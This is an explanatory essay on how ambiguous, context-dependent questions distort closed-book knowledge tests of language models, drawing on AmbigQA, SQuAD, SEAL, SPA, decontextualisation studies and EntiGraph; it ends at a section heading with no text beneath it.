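Su and Cardie tested whether models point out ambiguous questions. If they did, evaluators could remove the questions they flagged. The test used 1,000 AmbigQA items, 425 unambiguous and 575 ambiguous. The ambiguous items came with 2,460 rewritten versions, each with a single intended answer. Ten models answered all the questions with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The table gives the percentage correct for five of them, first without passages and then with them.

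| Model | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions | Rewritten questions | All rewrites of a question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.7 → 73.4 | 53.2 → 59.3 | 55.0 → 58.9 | 21.4 → 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 → 72.9 | 53.4 → 56.2 | 55.4 → 57.4 | 20.2 → 23.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.9 → 72.5 | 54.8 → 61.2 | 54.3 → 54.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.5 → 68.2 | 43.8 → 54.6 | 40.2 → 47.0 | 11.1 → 15.7 |
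| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.9 → 62.4 | 37.9 → 52.2 | 28.3 → 42.7 | 7.1 → 13.4 |

Averaged over all ten models, accuracy without passages was 54% on unambiguous questions and 46% on ambiguous ones. With passages, it was 67% and 55%. Su and Cardie suggest that passages help less with ambiguous questions because passages supply missing facts but can't reveal what the questioner meant. They write that every model did worse on ambiguous questions in both conditions, but their own figures show Qwen2.5-14B doing four points better on them without passages.

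Without passages, most of the ten models scored lower on the rewritten questions than on the ambiguous originals, and GPT-4.1 gained less than two points. This is probably because a model can answer an ambiguous question using whichever meaning it knows best, while the rewrites also ask about the obscure meanings. GPT-4.1 got every rewrite right for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions. A right answer to an ambiguous question is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the other answers.

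Su and Cardie next asked the models directly whether each question was ambiguous. Without passages, GPT-4o recognised 80.3% of the ambiguous questions but also called 61.9% of the unambiguous ones ambiguous. GPT-4 tended to call questions unambiguous and recognised only 15.0% of the ambiguous ones. With both groups weighted equally, the ten models were right between 51% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Passages raised the best result to 67%.

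When the models were simply answering, their replies almost never included a request for clarification. Without passages, 0.2% to 4.9% of replies to ambiguous questions included one, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, but its rate was slightly higher for unambiguous questions (5.4%), so the ambiguity wasn't prompting the requests. With passages, the rates were even lower for most models.

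Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. It is well supported that they don't show it, but doubtful that these models recognise it, because their judgments were close to chance. AmbigQA counts even fine distinctions as ambiguity, which may partly explain that result. Current models are well ahead of all ten tested and may do better. Until someone shows that they do, an evaluator should expect a confident answer to an ambiguous question, with nothing in the answer to distinguish it from an ordinary mistake.

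### Questions about the world and questions about a text

Shaier and colleagues divide datasets that come with passages into two types. In the first, the questions are about the world and the passage supplies helpful information. They place SQuAD, WikiQA and OpenBookQA here, and give the example "Who is the current president?" In the second, the questions are about the passage itself, such as what the narrator meant by a phrase. RACE, a collection of school reading exams, belongs to this type. They argue that only the first type can measure parametric knowledge, because nobody can answer questions of the second type without the passage except by luck.

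A question can be about the world and still be unusable in a closed-book test. SQuAD's questions are about the world, but by one count 31% of a sample need the passage. Even the example given with that count leaves out the country and the date.

The claim about the second type fails when the text was in the training data. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find details in very long texts, using 2,305 questions about 89 novels written by people with a background in English literature. The questions are plainly about a text, but 65 of the novels are in the public domain and free to download from Project Gutenberg, an online library, so a language model could easily have trained on them. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 before designing the questions, looking for weak points in the models' memory of novels as well as in their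 reading of long texts.

*OWL* (2025) tested how well models recall individual books, in one test by blanking out a character's name in a passage and asking the model to restore it. Models did well on famous titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*. Since the passage doesn't contain the name, a correct answer has to come from the weights unless it is a lucky guess. The model may have learned the name from a summary or study guide rather than from the novel.

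Accuracy was close to zero on less prominent books, so the counterexample does not extend to them. For an obscure story in a school exam, Shaier and colleagues are right in practice.

The type of dataset matters less than whether the question identifies the text it is about and whether the model has had a chance to learn what that text contains. "What did the narrator mean?" is ambiguous however much text the model was trained on. Naming the novel fixes that, and the question then works like any other question about a thing in the world. Yang and colleagues rely on this in their study of knowledge injection, which uses questions about particular articles and short books. Shaier and colleagues would exclude such questions, but Yang and colleagues' training gives the model a chance to learn what those texts contain.

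## How much do ambiguous questions distort the score?

Ambiguous questions don't lower the score of a model that has learned none of the answers, because it would have got those questions wrong anyway. The more answers a model has learned, the more its score drops. A short formula gives the size of the drop.

Let $a$ be the share of questions in a closed-book test that are self-contained, and $k$ the share of the tested facts that the model knows. Assume that the model answers a self-contained question correctly exactly when it knows the fact. On the other questions it succeeds at some rate $g$, by luck or by hitting on the meaning the writer had in mind. In a test of $N$ questions, the self-contained ones yield $aNk$ right answers and the ambiguous ones $(1-a)Ng$. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the score:

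$$S = ak + (1-a)g.$$

For SQuAD, Clark and Gardner's count suggests $a = 0.674$ for the questions alone and $a = 0.90$ when each comes with its article's title. The table shows the resulting scores when $g = 0$.

| Facts the model knows | Score on bare questions | Score with titles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 45.0% |
| 80% | 53.9% | 72.0% |
| 100% | 67.4% | 90.0% |

A model that knows 80% of the facts scores 54% on the bare questions and 72% on the questions with titles, though its weights are the same both times. The gap between knowledge and score is $k - S = (1-a)(k-g)$, which is 26 points without titles and 8 with them.

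Ambiguous questions also shrink measured gains. If training raises $k$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the score on the bare questions rises from 33.7% to 53.9%, so a true gain of 30 points looks like a gain of about 20. As long as $g$ stays the same, the measured gain is $a$ times the true gain.

Some ways of reporting gains make this worse. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which trains models on SQuAD passages, divides the gain in accuracy by the distance between the starting score and 100%. In the example above, that gives $0.202 / 0.663$, or 30%, although the model learned 60% of the facts it had been missing. Dividing by the distance from the starting score to 67.4%, the highest score available when $g = 0$, would give the correct 60%.

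### When the formula fails

If $k$ means accuracy on the self-contained questions, the formula is exact, because the overall score is the weighted average of the scores on the two groups of questions. The assumptions matter only when someone uses the formula to infer what a model knows from its score.

One assumption is that the model knows the facts behind the ambiguous questions as well as it knows the others. That could easily be wrong, because a question that depends heavily on its paragraph may ask about a small detail that appears nowhere else, and $k$ would then be lower for that group. The formula also leaves out lucky guesses on clear questions and facts that the model has stored but can't recall when asked. Finally, it treats every question as either clear or ambiguous, although many are only slightly ambiguous.

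Setting $g$ to zero, or assuming that it stays constant, is riskier. Suppose a model picks the intended meaning of an ambiguous question with probability $p$, and then answers correctly if it knows the fact. If the two are independent, $g = pk$ and

$$S = k\,[a + (1-a)p].$$

Now $g$ rises with knowledge, so ambiguity shrinks the measured gain less than the simple version predicts. With $p = 0.3$, the true gain of 30 points appears as 23.

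Training can also change $p$. A model that has just been trained on a lot of text about Harvard is more likely to take "the school" to mean Harvard. If $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5 while $k$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the score on the bare SQuAD questions rises from 33.7% to 67.0%. This 33-point gain is slightly larger than the true gain of 30 points, so ambiguous questions can exaggerate progress as well as hide it.

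Ambiguous questions can even reverse a ranking. A model with $k = 0.8$ and $g = 0$ scores 53.9%, and one with $k = 0.7$ and $g = 0.3$ scores 57.0%. The second model scores higher, even though it has learned less, because it is better at guessing what the questioner meant.

### A weak model on SQuAD

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, tested BART-large on SQuAD questions without the passages. They wanted every question to have a known source text that they could also use for training. They fine-tuned the model on SQuAD question-answer pairs, and it then answered 1.5% of 2,930 other SQuAD questions correctly. Fine-tuned and tested the same way, it scored 30.0% on WebQuestions, 24.9% on TriviaQA and 23.0% on Natural Questions.

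When they describe the dataset, they don't mention removing questions that need the accompanying passage. They also write that nobody had used SQuAD for closed-book questions before, but Petroni and colleagues had done so in 2019.

The missing filter can't explain much of the result. With $g = 0$ and $a = 0.674$, a score of 1.5% corresponds to knowing 2.2% of the facts. Wang and colleagues point instead to the overlap between training and test questions. In a sample of SQuAD test questions, only 1.0% had a close equivalent in the training set, compared with 27.5% to 33.6% in the other three datasets. On WebQuestions, 604 of BART's 609 right answers also appeared as answers in the training set, so much of its apparent knowledge there may have come from the fine-tuning questions.

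They then trained BART on the SQuAD passages before training it on the question-answer pairs, and the score rose only to 1.8%. To test whether the model had stored the passages, they blanked out the answers in the text and had it restore them, a task they call reciting. The rest of the passage is left in, so it is clear which school or which reforms the text is about. BART restored 2.7% of the answers after training on all 20,279 passages and 66.3% after training on only 547.

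The smaller set allows a rough check on how much ambiguity matters. If BART could use 66.3% of the facts to answer questions, the formula with $a = 0.674$ and $g = 0$ predicts a score of about 45%. Wizwand's *Question Answering on SQuAD 547 passages 1.1 (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists the actual exact-match score as 2.3%. A better fine-tuning method raised it to 4.6%. Ambiguous questions can account for about 22 points of the 64-point gap between reciting and answering. Most of the rest must have some other cause. Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to recall stored text in answer to a question.

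### SEAL

Ambiguous questions lower the scores of later models more, because those models know more of the answers. Researchers still use SQuAD to test knowledge injection. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example. It introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training text, and tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

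The model first reads a passage and writes a list of implications, which may be inferences from the passage or restatements of it. Zweiger and colleagues call this list a self-edit and fine-tune the model on it using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage, and use its accuracy as a reward for the self-edit.

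An outer loop uses these rewards to teach the model to write better self-edits. In each of two rounds, the team took 50 passages from SQuAD's training set and had the model write five self-edits for each. They tried every self-edit with three different random seeds, for a total of 750 fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. They then kept the best self-edit for each passage and trained the model to produce more like it.

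Because the reward is a closed-book score, ambiguous questions may affect the training as well as the final test. A self-edit could earn a high reward either by teaching the model the facts or by making it treat any vague question as if it were about the passage it has just learned.

The final test used 974 questions about 200 passages from SQuAD's evaluation set. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer directly and concisely, followed by the question without its passage. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, using the question, the gold answer and the model's answer, with instructions to rely only on the gold answer and ignore outside knowledge. If a model answered correctly about a different school from the one the question's writer had in mind, the grader would mark it wrong.

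The team ran the test in two ways. In the single-passage test, they trained the model on one passage, asked it only that passage's questions, and started afresh for the next. In the other test, they trained one model on all 200 passages and asked it all 974 questions. The table gives the percentages from the first version of the paper, released in June 2025.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
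|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on rewritten versions helped more, and SEAL's self-edits worked slightly better than rewrites from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

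### One passage or two hundred

With 200 passages instead of one, SEAL's score was 3.2 points lower and the score with GPT-4.1's text was 6.9 points lower. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is gradient interference, in which the weight changes for one passage partly undo those for another.

Ambiguity is another possible explanation. A model that has just trained on a single passage about reforms may take "the reforms" to mean the ones in that passage. After training on 200 passages, several of which may mention reforms, it may be less likely to pick the right ones. It could store every fact equally well in both cases and still score lower in the second. In the formula, $g$ would fall while $k$ stayed the same.

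Nobody appears to have tested this inference. It is numerically possible, since with $a = 0.674$ a ten-point fall in $g$ would be enough to produce SEAL's drop. The drop with GPT-4.1's text would require a 21-point fall.

One result in the table counts against both explanations. The score with the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning, rose from 39.7% to 41.0%, though interference and ambiguity should each have lowered it. The rise is only about 13 questions, so it could be chance. It could also come from the extra training text, because the model trained on five self-edits per passage in the 200-passage version and one in the other. The number of training epochs and the learning settings differed too.

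A proper test would keep the amount of text per passage the same and label each of the 974 questions as self-contained or ambiguous before looking at any answers. If ambiguity causes the drop, scores should fall mainly for the ambiguous questions, whereas interference should lower them for both groups. The evaluator could then rewrite the ambiguous questions to stand alone and test the same trained models on them. Any part of the drop that disappears after the rewrite was due to the wording, because the weights haven't changed.

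### SPA and the missing ceiling

If a third of the questions had no clear meaning and $g$ were zero, no model could score above 67.4%, however much it was trained. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scored far higher. They followed SEAL's set-up (200 SQuAD passages, 974 questions and Qwen2.5-7B) but used much more training text.

They wrote seven prompts that ask a model to rework a passage in different forms, such as a list of key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. They ran these prompts up to 3,200 times per passage, generating about 120 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 4,000 times the length of the original passages. Their method doesn't use reinforcement learning. For comparison, they generated the same amount of text with several other methods.

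| Training text, 120 million tokens | Score without passages |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.31% |
| SEAL's self-edits | 74.23% |
| Rephrased passages | 86.86% |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.63% |
| Active Reading, in which the model devises its own study strategies | 90.25% |
| SPA | 91.27% |

Before SPA's training, the model scored 91.38% when given the passages. Its score from memory after training was within about one question of that, out of 974.

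Tang and colleagues also report a score of 58.2% with five samples per passage, the number SEAL used, and 70.74% with 27. The 58.2% is far above the 43.8% in SEAL's first version. A change in grading may explain a little of that gap. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes answers and then invents another question, which can lead the grader to mark a right answer wrong, so Tang and colleagues graded only the first paragraph. But that change should also have helped the untrained model, which scored 31.31%, slightly below the 32.7% in SEAL's test.

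The 58.2% is more probably SEAL's own revised result. VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* reports that the team later released an expanded version of the paper. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a summary of the method, lists 58.2% for SEAL with 200 passages and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's text. It still gives 47.0% for SEAL with a single passage. If those figures are right, SEAL did better with 200 passages than with one, so there is no drop to explain. Interference and ambiguity could both still be lowering the score, hidden by the benefit of five self-edits per passage, but the scores would no longer be evidence for either.

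It also matters whether the model saw the article's title with each question. One test question in Tang and colleagues' paper begins "Topic: 1973 oil crisis" and then asks when Chrysler stopped making its full-sized luxury model. The topic looks like the title of the Wikipedia article. They describe their evaluation as almost the same as SEAL's, so what SEAL's paper calls the question may also have included a title. If so, the right value of $a$ for both studies is closer to 0.90, and ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for the original drop. For ambiguity to explain that drop, $g$ would have had to fall by 32 points for SEAL and by 69 for GPT-4.1's text, which is hard to believe.

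Even with titles, SPA's score is slightly above the supposed limit of 90%. Even if the model knew every fact, it must have answered about 13% of the remaining ambiguous questions correctly. Without titles, that figure would be 73%. Some of this may be due to sampling, since Clark and Gardner's count comes from a different set of questions.

Training has probably also made ambiguous questions easier. Clark and Gardner's count applies to a reader new to the passages, whereas the model has trained on thousands of versions of the same 200 passages. It can probably link "the reforms" to the passage about reforms, and an odd detail in a question may be enough to identify the passage. The limit therefore depends on what the model has recently learned as well as on how the questions are worded.

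If this is right, SPA's 91.27% is good evidence that the weights hold the content of the passages, but it doesn't show that the questions are self-contained. Training the same model on a few thousand more passages that don't contradict the original facts, including some about other reforms and schools, should then lower its score on the ambiguous questions more than on the clear ones.

In the same comparison, SEAL's score levelled off at about 74%, but other training text took the same model to 91% on the same questions. SEAL's score probably levelled off because the model kept training on much the same sentences. Tang and colleagues found that SEAL's self-edits had become highly repetitive, and a standard compression program shrank them about 19-fold, compared with about 4-fold for SPA's text. Someone who believed in a limit near 67% might have attributed the 74% score to ambiguous questions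 and lucky guesses, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the questions are at fault.

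## How are questions made to stand alone?

The easiest fix is to put the document's title in front of each question. A program can do this for a whole dataset, and by Clark and Gardner's count it would raise the share of clear questions in SQuAD from 67% to about 90%. In Yang and colleagues' test of knowledge injection, each question includes the title and author of the article. But a title doesn't make clear which reforms a question refers to if the article describes several.

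Replacing pronouns and vague descriptions with names takes more work. Coreference software does this automatically by working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, then replacing "she" with "Taylor Swift", for example. It fails when there is no word to replace. *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* (2020), a study of questions from conversations, gives the example "What are good sources in food?" A human editor changed this to "What are good sources of melatonin in food?", adding a subject missing from the original. Repairs like this require someone to read the passage and rewrite the question.

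### Decontextualisation

Rewriting text so that it makes sense by itself is called decontextualisation. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defined the task for single sentences. A rewrite is valid if a reader can interpret it with no context and it is true under the same conditions as the original sentence, read with the sentences before it. The rewrite doesn't have to preserve what the original merely implied. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and hears that "their best result" was reaching the 2018 final, the rewrite must name the team and the tournament, but it can lose the implied "no".

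Choi and colleagues allowed only small edits:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or description with a name | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Delete a linking phrase | "For instance" disappears from the start of the sentence |
| Narrow a noun | "All fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
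| Narrow the whole sentence | "At the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" goes on the end |
| Add optional background | Charles Darwin becomes "an English naturalist and biologist" |

Twenty-eight annotators edited sentences from Wikipedia, spending about four minutes on each. In the training set of 11,290 sentences, they changed 60%, left 31% unchanged and judged 9% impossible to fix with small edits, often because the sentence was part of a story. In a pilot study, news and literary text were much harder to edit than Wikipedia, and within Wikipedia, technical articles were harder than those about popular history and culture.

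Annotators disagreed about what "stands alone" means. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence could be made to stand alone, but nearly all sentences could, so chance would produce much of that agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.30.

The team then fine-tuned T5 to make the edits. Two of the authors compared its rewrites with human ones on 100 sentences that both had edited. They judged 67.5% of the model's rewrites sufficiently and correctly decontextualised, against 78.5% of the human ones. The model mostly erred by editing too little. It relied heavily on the page title and sometimes left references to other people and things unclear. The human figure is more worrying for anyone building a test, because about one careful rewrite in five still fell short.

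This definition is also too lenient for a closed-book test in one respect. Choi and colleagues assume that the reader of the rewrite shares the original's time and place, so they can leave "thus far" in the sentence about Croatia, but a test question would need a date.

### Rewriting a question

A question is neither true nor false, so the definition needs adapting. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that fit questions better. If $\mathcal{W}(x)$ is the set of correct answers to an ambiguous question $x$, a valid rewrite has exactly one correct answer $y$, and $y$ is in $\mathcal{W}(x)$. For example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" can be rewritten to name the 1967 film, where the answer is Sterling Holloway, or the 2016 film, where it is Scarlett Johansson. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" also has one correct answer, but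 it isn't a valid rewrite because that answer is not in $\mathcal{W}(x)$.

Reading-comprehension questions need a stricter condition. Without its passage, "Where was he born?" could be about any man, so a rewrite about the wrong man would meet a looser condition. The rewrite must have the same answer that the original question had with its passage. It must also ask about the same fact, because two questions can share an answer and still test different knowledge.

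Human rewriters sometimes fail to meet even the looser conditions. Tang, Tomov and colleagues reviewed the rewrites in AmbigQA and found one about the "Eliminator girls" in a ZZ Top video that still had three right answers. Another set of rewrites turned a question about when a television series started into questions about individual episodes.

Language models now do much of this work. In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) had a model split a sentence and its paragraph into short units of meaning, mark the unclear units, find the parts of the paragraph that explain them, and rewrite the sentence. They used the sentences that Choi and colleagues had collected. The method failed to decontextualise 7% of sentences with GPT-4o, 9% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 25% for coreference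 software. A rewrite typically needs very little of the passage. The human rewrites used about six words from paragraphs that averaged 137.

The 7% is probably generous. One rewrite that Deng and colleagues present as a success concerns an actress who left a soap opera in 1988. The model correctly replaced "She" with the character's name, but it also ended the sentence with "until Davidson's return in 1999", which makes no sense there.

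Models that rewrite text can also add facts from memory. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports a hand check of 80 language-model outputs, of which 76 passed. Three of the four failures contained information that wasn't in the source, such as the expansion of an abbreviation. In a test question, such an addition could be wrong, or it could help the tested model find the answer.

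Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, applied such rewriting to whole benchmarks, including SQuAD. A language model rewrote each question using background text from which another model had removed the answer. A judge model then discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original or revealed more of the answer. Accuracy rose by 13 points on average when the context contained only the rewritten question.

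Majurski and Matuszek credit the gain to clearer questions, but their example suggests that hints also contributed. The original question is what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The rewritten question is which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers operate in. This is an improvement because it makes clear what sort of answer would count, but the background text doesn't mention the spectrum. The idea probably came from the correct answer, which the rewriting model had also received, by the paper's description. The judge checks whether a question contains its answer, so it may well miss a question that only hints at it.

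### Writing new questions

Evaluators who have documents but no questions can avoid much of the rewriting by requiring self-contained questions from the start. *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for two collections, Common Corpus and the Chinese-language CCI. It uses a closed-book test to evaluate a form of knowledge injection that trains a model to reproduce documents, then trains it on questions and answers, and finally blends its weights with the original model's to restore general skills.

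A language model first read a chunk of a document and listed its "anchors", which were things a reader could identify independently, such as a named method, device or technical term. "This method" could not be an anchor. The model then decided which of six question types the chunk could support, such as factual extraction, mechanism or comparison. Next, it wrote a question that had to name the anchor, make sense without the document and avoid "this", "above" and "according to the text". A validation step checked the question against mostly the same rules, and a model wrote the answer from the same chunk.

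| Stage | Common Corpus | CCI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents kept | 51.4% of 4,001 | 95.6% of 7,000 |
| Chunks kept | 80.8% of 6,593 | 96.7% of 11,793 |
| Questions judged valid | 48.4% of 77,224 | 71.4% of 140,148 |
| Question-answer pairs kept | 44.6% of 37,397 | 62.6% of 100,096 |
| Pairs used for training | 14,258 | 10,926 |
| Pairs used for testing | 750 | 575 |

Only 22% of the questions written for Common Corpus and 45% of those for CCI passed the last two filters. The writing prompt had already stated the rules, so telling a model to write self-contained questions is not enough. The validator also rejected questions for being vague or having no clear answer, so references to the text didn't cause all the failures.

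A few bad questions could still remain. The pipeline kept a question whenever the validator's reply was unreadable, which happened 45 times. An automatic search of the final 26,509 pairs found one that still contained "according to the text". Kou and colleagues say that such checks don't replace human validation. A search for forbidden phrases doesn't test whether a named anchor identifies only one thing, so an ambiguous anchor such as "the cooling module" could pass.

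The table below gives the percentage of test answers that a panel of language models judged at least partly correct.

| Model | Common Corpus, before training | After | CCI, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 55.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.1 | 34.1 | 27.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 50.5 | 70.6 | 76.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.3 | 37.5 | 34.1 | 53.9 |

Every model improved, so the questions do detect what the training added. But Qwen3-4B already scored 70.6% before the training, which is a reason for caution. A question that names a well-known technical term is easy to understand without the document, and often easy to answer without it too.

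### Discarding what still fails

Filters for generated questions differ in which flaws they detect. A filter in *RARE* (2026) rejects "According to the table above, which environmental policy is most effective?" because it refers to a table. The filter accepts "What methods are most effective for carbon emission reduction?", which doesn't refer to any outside material but has no single correct answer.

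The prompt in *Enoki* (2026) is broader and has a model reject questions that reveal their answer, mention the passage or aren't "standalone". But the model makes these judgements with the passage in its context, much like the SQuAD workers, who had the passage in front of them and never noticed that "the school" was unclear. It would be safer to judge each question twice, once with the passage to confirm the answer and once without it to check that the question makes sense.

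### The Harvard question

The question "What individual is the school named after?" is unclear without its article. Inserting the article's title gives "What individual is Harvard University named after?", which is clear but contains most of the answer. A model whose training data never mentioned John Harvard could reply "someone called Harvard", and a lenient grader would accept it.

An evaluator could take the name out and describe the university instead. "What individual is the university in Cambridge, Massachusetts, named after?" doesn't reveal the answer, but Lesley University is also in Cambridge and is named after its founder, Edith Lesley. "The oldest university in the United States" identifies Harvard better, although other universities dispute the title. It also requires the model to know a second fact, so if the model answers wrongly, the evaluator can't tell whether it didn't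 know who Harvard was named after or failed to identify Harvard from the description.

More detail would make clear which university is meant, but each detail also gives the model another way to work out the answer. The prompt in *GACC-Bench* (2026) forbids copying answer values or decisive conclusions into a question. That rule would rule out the surname but not a hint about the man's profession or the century he lived in.

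The best version probably keeps "Harvard University" and requires the full name. Some of the clue remains, because "John" is an easy guess for a seventeenth-century Englishman. The evaluator can estimate how much the clue helps by asking the same question about an invented institution, such as Brandell University. If the model confidently names a John Brandell, it is getting the answer from the wording. When no wording is both clear and free of clues, the evaluator should drop the question.

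### Checking a finished question

A good way to check the wording is to show the question to two people who haven't read the document and have each write down what they think it means, including who or what it is about, the period it covers and what kind of answer would count. If their descriptions differ, the question needs more work. Asking whether they understand the question is a much weaker check, because a reader who has settled on one meaning will say yes. Agreement among annotators was low in Choi and colleagues' study, which is a reason not to rely on a single reader.

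Someone should then search for the answer with several differently worded queries. The workers in Min and colleagues' study usually needed more than one query and more than one Wikipedia page. If the searches turn up two defensible answers, the evaluator can narrow the question or accept both. For private or newly written documents, the search has to cover the collection itself.

A language model can do a rough version of this check. Tang, Tomov and colleagues ask a model six times to list every plausible answer to a question. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead only to that answer, then answers the new question ten times. The method keeps the original answer if it comes back at least six times. On 100 carefully corrected ambiguous questions, the method recovered on average about 68% of the valid answers that GPT-5.5 could produce. Finding two answers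 is useful evidence that a question is ambiguous, but because the method misses some answers, a question may still be ambiguous when it finds only one.

The answer must also stay the same over time. Tang, Tomov and colleagues classify "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as unambiguous because it has one answer at any given moment, but a test may be used for years, and the answer can change in that time. Adding "as of 1 January 2017" to the question keeps the answer from changing. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, includes only questions whose answers shouldn't change.

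A good check on any rewrite is to give the finished question to a reader who has the source document. If the reader no longer gets the gold answer, the rewrite has changed the question.

### Questions nobody would ask

Few people would type a question that names an article, its author and a date, so a test made of such questions may be a poor measure of how a model handles ordinary requests. The extra words can also affect the result. Zhang and Choi found that adding dates lowered a small model's accuracy even on questions whose answers never change.

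Ordinary questions can be short because the people asking them rely on a shared situation. A test question has no such context, so its wording must include everything needed to understand it. Real search queries are natural, but Min and colleagues' annotators found more than one answer to about half of the queries they examined. A test of how well a model serves its users should include such ambiguous questions, perhaps with credit for asking what the user meant, but they are a poor way to find out whether a particular fact is in the weights.

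Self-contained questions can also sound natural. In *DR Pixel*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted natural questions about scientific papers to test search systems. They gave a language model each paper's abstract and some added findings, but not the full text, so that it would ask what a curious reader might ask. Human experts then reviewed the questions and reworded them to sound natural, leaving a set of 500. The same editing would suit a closed-book test, as long as someone then checks that no necessary name or date has been removed.

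Extra words may lower accuracy, but an evaluator can measure the effect. She can take questions that were already clear, add a title or date as she did for the unclear ones, and ask the model both versions. Any fall in the score comes from the added words, since neither the facts nor the weights have changed.

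## What does a complete test look like?

The 2024 study of synthetic continued pretraining has all the parts of a closed-book test. Yang and colleagues chose documents that models mostly hadn't learned, reworded the questions to stand alone, trained a model on the content, and scored it before and after. They also ran an open-book test with the same questions.

The documents are 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading test that uses long texts. They range from science fiction to journalism and average about 5,000 tokens, for a total of 1.3 million. Each text has 10 to 20 multiple-choice questions with four options.

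The original questions assume the reader has just finished the text, as in "What does the author think about...". Yang and colleagues began every question with the article's title and author, as in "In the context of article Defining Decay Down by David Plotz". They call the resulting 4,609 questions unambiguous, although a title can't clear up every vague reference to something in the article.

### Was the corpus obscure enough?

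If a model already knows the texts, training on them adds little. Yang and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already knew the articles by giving them the questions, first without the articles and then with the whole article in the context. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 44.81% to 72.60%, and GPT-4's from 51.30% to 86.09%. They concluded from these large gaps that the corpus was obscure enough.

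That is reasonable, since even GPT-4 had plenty left to learn. But its closed-book score was about twice the 25% expected from random guessing, so it either remembered some of the texts or worked out answers from the titles and options, and the check doesn't show which. The starting score of the model they went on to train, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B, is more useful. It scored 39.49% before training, which already includes whatever it knew or could guess.

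### How EntiGraph works

Yang and colleagues expanded the training text beyond the articles with their method, EntiGraph, in which a second language model writes a large amount of new text about each article. In the main experiment, that model was GPT-4 Turbo.

First, GPT-4 Turbo reads an article, summarises it and lists its entities, which can be people, places, objects or concepts. It then receives the article again with two entities from the list. It retells the article twice, emphasising a different entity each time, and discusses how the two interact. A program repeats this for every pair of entities and for some groups of three. For one of the stories, "Beach Scene" by Marshall King, a pair might be the ocean and Purnie, an animal who can stop time.

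Thirty entities make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so EntiGraph can generate a lot of text from even a short article without repeating a request. It produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals. The team trained Llama 3 8B on this text twice, with about a tenth of the training batches coming from ordinary pretraining data to limit forgetting. At the team's estimated training speed, that takes about 41 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

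Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph rearranges facts into a form that is easier to learn. It isn't meant to add new ones. An article may relate A to B in one paragraph and B to C in another, and a model trained on the article may never learn how A relates to C. EntiGraph can produce a passage that states the relation between A and C directly.

They turned this idea into a simplified mathematical model, in which knowledge consists of links between pairs of entities. The source text states each possible link with probability $p$, and training on the source stores only those links. Each round of EntiGraph then picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated links leads from the first entity to the second, the new text states the direct link, along with links from the first entity to everything on the way. After $t$ rounds, the share of links that the model knows is approximately

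$$\text{Acc}_t \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $C$ depends on how many pairs a chain connects, $a_k$ is the chance that one round adds a particular link, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of links with that chance. Links that lie on many chains appear early and the rest take much longer, so accuracy rises quickly, then slowly, then levels off. Links that nobody could deduce from the source never appear.

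### The closed-book results

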